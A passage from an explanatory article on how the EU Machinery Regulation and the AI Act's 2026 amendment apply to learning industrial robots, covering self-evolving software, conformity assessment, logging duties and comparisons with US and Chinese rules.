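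But recital 55 describes the exempt software more narrowly, as also being "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets only half of the description, because its responses, such as its response to a dark glove, were trained rather than programmed. Recital 54 justifies the outside assessment on the grounds of opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. Freezing a network doesn't reduce its opacity or its dependence on training data.

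The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "evolving", but Intertek's better serves the purpose of the law. The wording alone doesn't settle the question, so a cautious maker would involve a notified body.

The dispute matters less for detectors sold separately. Devices that detect people are on another list, and a maker may assess these itself only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. European standards bodies adopt harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference of such a standard, authorities presume that a product following the standard meets the requirements it covers. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, no harmonised standards on AI are available under the regulation yet. A supplier of a learned detector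 would therefore probably need a notified body even if "self-evolving" excluded frozen models. The dispute matters most when a maker builds a frozen detector into its own robot, because on the narrow reading that robot may be on neither list.

### When learning moves the arm but doesn't protect people

The handover robot's policy moves the arm, while a conventional laser scanner and safety controller stop it. The outside assessment applies only to learning that ensures a safety function, which by legal definition must serve a protective measure. If the scanner and controller provide all the protection the risk assessment relies on, the policy has no safety function in this sense. The maker may then do its own assessment of the robot, however large the policy is.

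A maker that relies on the learned policy for protection may need a notified body to assess the robot. This could happen if, for example, the risk assessment states that a collision is unlikely because the robot has learned to pause 60 centimetres from the worker. Makers therefore have a reason not to count on learned caution in the risk assessment. Leaving it out is also sensible engineering, but it means that nobody outside the company has to examine the policy, which is the component most likely to do something unexpected.

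Annex III still applies to the whole robot. It covers control systems with self-evolving "behaviour or logic" that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. This wording is broader than that in the list for outside assessment, because it doesn't mention machine learning. The handover robot's distance rule, which adds a millimetre when the worker steps back, is simple arithmetic, but it could well count as self-evolving logic.

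The requirements for such systems in the European Union's regulation include the following:

- The robot must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the robot so that it stays safe.
- The risk assessment must include hazards from the intended evolution of its behaviour, as far as the maker can foresee them when it sells the robot.
- Where relevant, the robot must respond to people appropriately and tell operators in an understandable way "what it is going to do and why".

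All machines must also be designed so that neither the machine nor an operator can change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. The handover robot's maker has to consider every pace and distance the adaptive personality system can reach. If the system can raise the robot's approach speed to 0.5 metres per second, the robot must stay within the force limit at that speed, even if it left the factory set to 0.3.

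Annex III also covers part of how a robot behaves towards the people working with it. Its maker must reduce the psychological stress of working with the machine and avoid letting the machine set the work rate. A handover robot that kept speeding up for a quick worker could therefore fail this requirement even if it never touched her.

### What the robot has to record

The regulation requires two kinds of log. One covers interventions and the versions of safety software installed after sale, and the maker must ensure it is available for five years after each installation. The other covers the decisions of software-based safety systems in robots with self-evolving behaviour, and the data must be kept for one year. Both logs are only for showing an authority that the robot complies, if the authority makes a reasoned request.

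These logs might not be enough to explain the accident described earlier, in which the adapted robot hits a worker's wrist. They would show which safety software was running and perhaps why it didn't stop the arm, but they wouldn't have to contain the policy's camera images or the commands that led to the blow. The robot also has to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, which may help. Swapping the statistics file that Tai studied would seem to count as such a change, though it is less certain that a slow drift in the preferred distance would.

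An authority can also ask for the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if it needs them to check compliance. The law defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand. A network's parameters don't fit that definition, so an inspector might receive only the readable code that loads the network.

### Updates and substantial modifications

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. A modification counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

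If the factory retrains the handover robot to deliver unsheathed blades and has to add a scanner and reprogram the safety controller, it probably becomes the legal manufacturer. If the original maker sends out a retrained policy every week, as it had planned from the start, that isn't a substantial modification, even if every movement changes. The old trial results would then be of little use, but this rule would not require new trials.

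Other provisions partly fill that gap. According to the recitals, the original risk assessment should cover software updates the maker foresees when it sells the robot. That is hard for a network nobody has trained yet, unless independent limits make its behaviour less important. If a notified body has certified a component, the maker must report any change to the approved type that may affect compliance and get additional approval for it. Retraining a certified person detector every week would therefore be slow and expensive, which is another reason to freeze it.

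### The AI Act and the 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets additional duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An AI safety component in a product is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment under EU product law. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) offer a general method for deciding which systems are high-risk, because a complete list isn't feasible.

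In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed machinery from the direct scope of most of these duties. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to show compliance.

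Industry argued for the change because makers risked having to assess the same system twice. According to EUROGIP, a maker might have had to assess a person-detecting vision system under the AI Act, then assess the complete machine, including that system, under the Machinery Regulation. Duplicate documents would cost money without necessarily making anyone safer. But according to the amendment's recitals, the AI Act already allowed makers to build its checks into their existing risk and quality management, so there may have been less duplication than industry suggested.

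Trade unions object that the change weakens protection. The amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The new duties may also come a year later than the AI Act's, which would have applied to such products from August 2027. If the Commission misses its deadline, the AI Act's direct duties still won't apply in the meantime.

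The list of what the Commission must carry over also leaves out the AI Act's duty on employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Other EU law still requires employers to consult workers about new technology, so only part of this protection is lost. Because the new rules will be health and safety requirements, they might not cover some forms of discrimination, such as a robot keeping different but safe distances from workers of different nationalities.

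Industry has the better argument about procedure, because the hazard depends on the whole machine, so a single assessment of the machine suits it. But the unions are more convincing about the period before August 2028, when makers will be selling learning robots that do not yet have to meet the AI-specific requirements.

The dispute over frozen models also affects whether the AI Act's requirements due in 2028 apply. If a frozen detector built into a robot isn't self-evolving, and nothing else makes an outside assessment compulsory, the detector isn't high-risk under the Act's test, so those requirements would not apply to it.

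Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems, including adaptive personality systems, that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The handover robot's software responds when a worker steps back, which is probably permissible, but a factory robot that read her mood from her face and voice, as NICO did with its players, would probably break the ban.

### The United States and China

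American rules put more of the responsibility on the employer. No general federal law requires makers to get industrial robots approved before selling them, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines, and on the employer's duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. That duty is hard to apply to unscripted behaviour, which can create hazards nobody has recognised yet. The American version of ISO 10218, called R15.06, is voluntary, though a buyer can require it in a contract.

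China combines general product law with national standards, some compulsory and others recommended. Its Product Quality Law requires industrial products that could endanger people to meet the relevant national or industry standards. If no such standard exists, the product still has to be safe. The Work Safety Law requires employers that introduce new equipment to understand its safety characteristics and to protect and train workers. Both laws would apply to a learning robot as to any other machine, but neither has an equivalent of the EU's rules on self-evolving behaviour.

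### What the handover robot's maker would have to show in early 2027

Suppose the maker sells the robot in the EU in February 2027 with a frozen policy, three adaptive settings, and a conventional scanner and safety controller that their suppliers have already had assessed where necessary. It could then carry out the conformity assessment itself. Its documentation would have to cover at least these points:

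| Subject | What the maker would have to show |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | It covers every pace, distance and persistence the robot can reach, foreseeable misuse and planned updates |
| Safety limits | Neither the policy nor the adaptive personality system can change them in a way that creates a hazard |
| Movement | The arm stays within its defined task and space, and a person can correct the robot at any time |
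| Contact and dropped parts | Speed, force and the shape of the parts are safe in this application, and the gripper doesn't let a part fall |
| Communication | The worker can understand what the robot is about to do |
| Records | The required logs work, and the robot can identify its safety software and show changes to it |
| Tests | Reports support these claims and describe the limits of any sensor-based system that controls safety |

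The maker would have to keep this documentation for at least ten years after the sale. The robot would not pass without the speed cap and padding discussed earlier.

If the maker replaced the laser scanner with a camera system that kept learning to recognise people, it would need a notified body to assess that system. If the camera's network were frozen, the maker would first have to decide which reading of "self-evolving" to follow and be ready to defend that choice to an authority.

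The regulation requires test reports but sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum failure rate for the policy. A manufacturer could report 300 or 300,000 handovers without a failure, and would have to justify that number as sufficient in the risk assessment.
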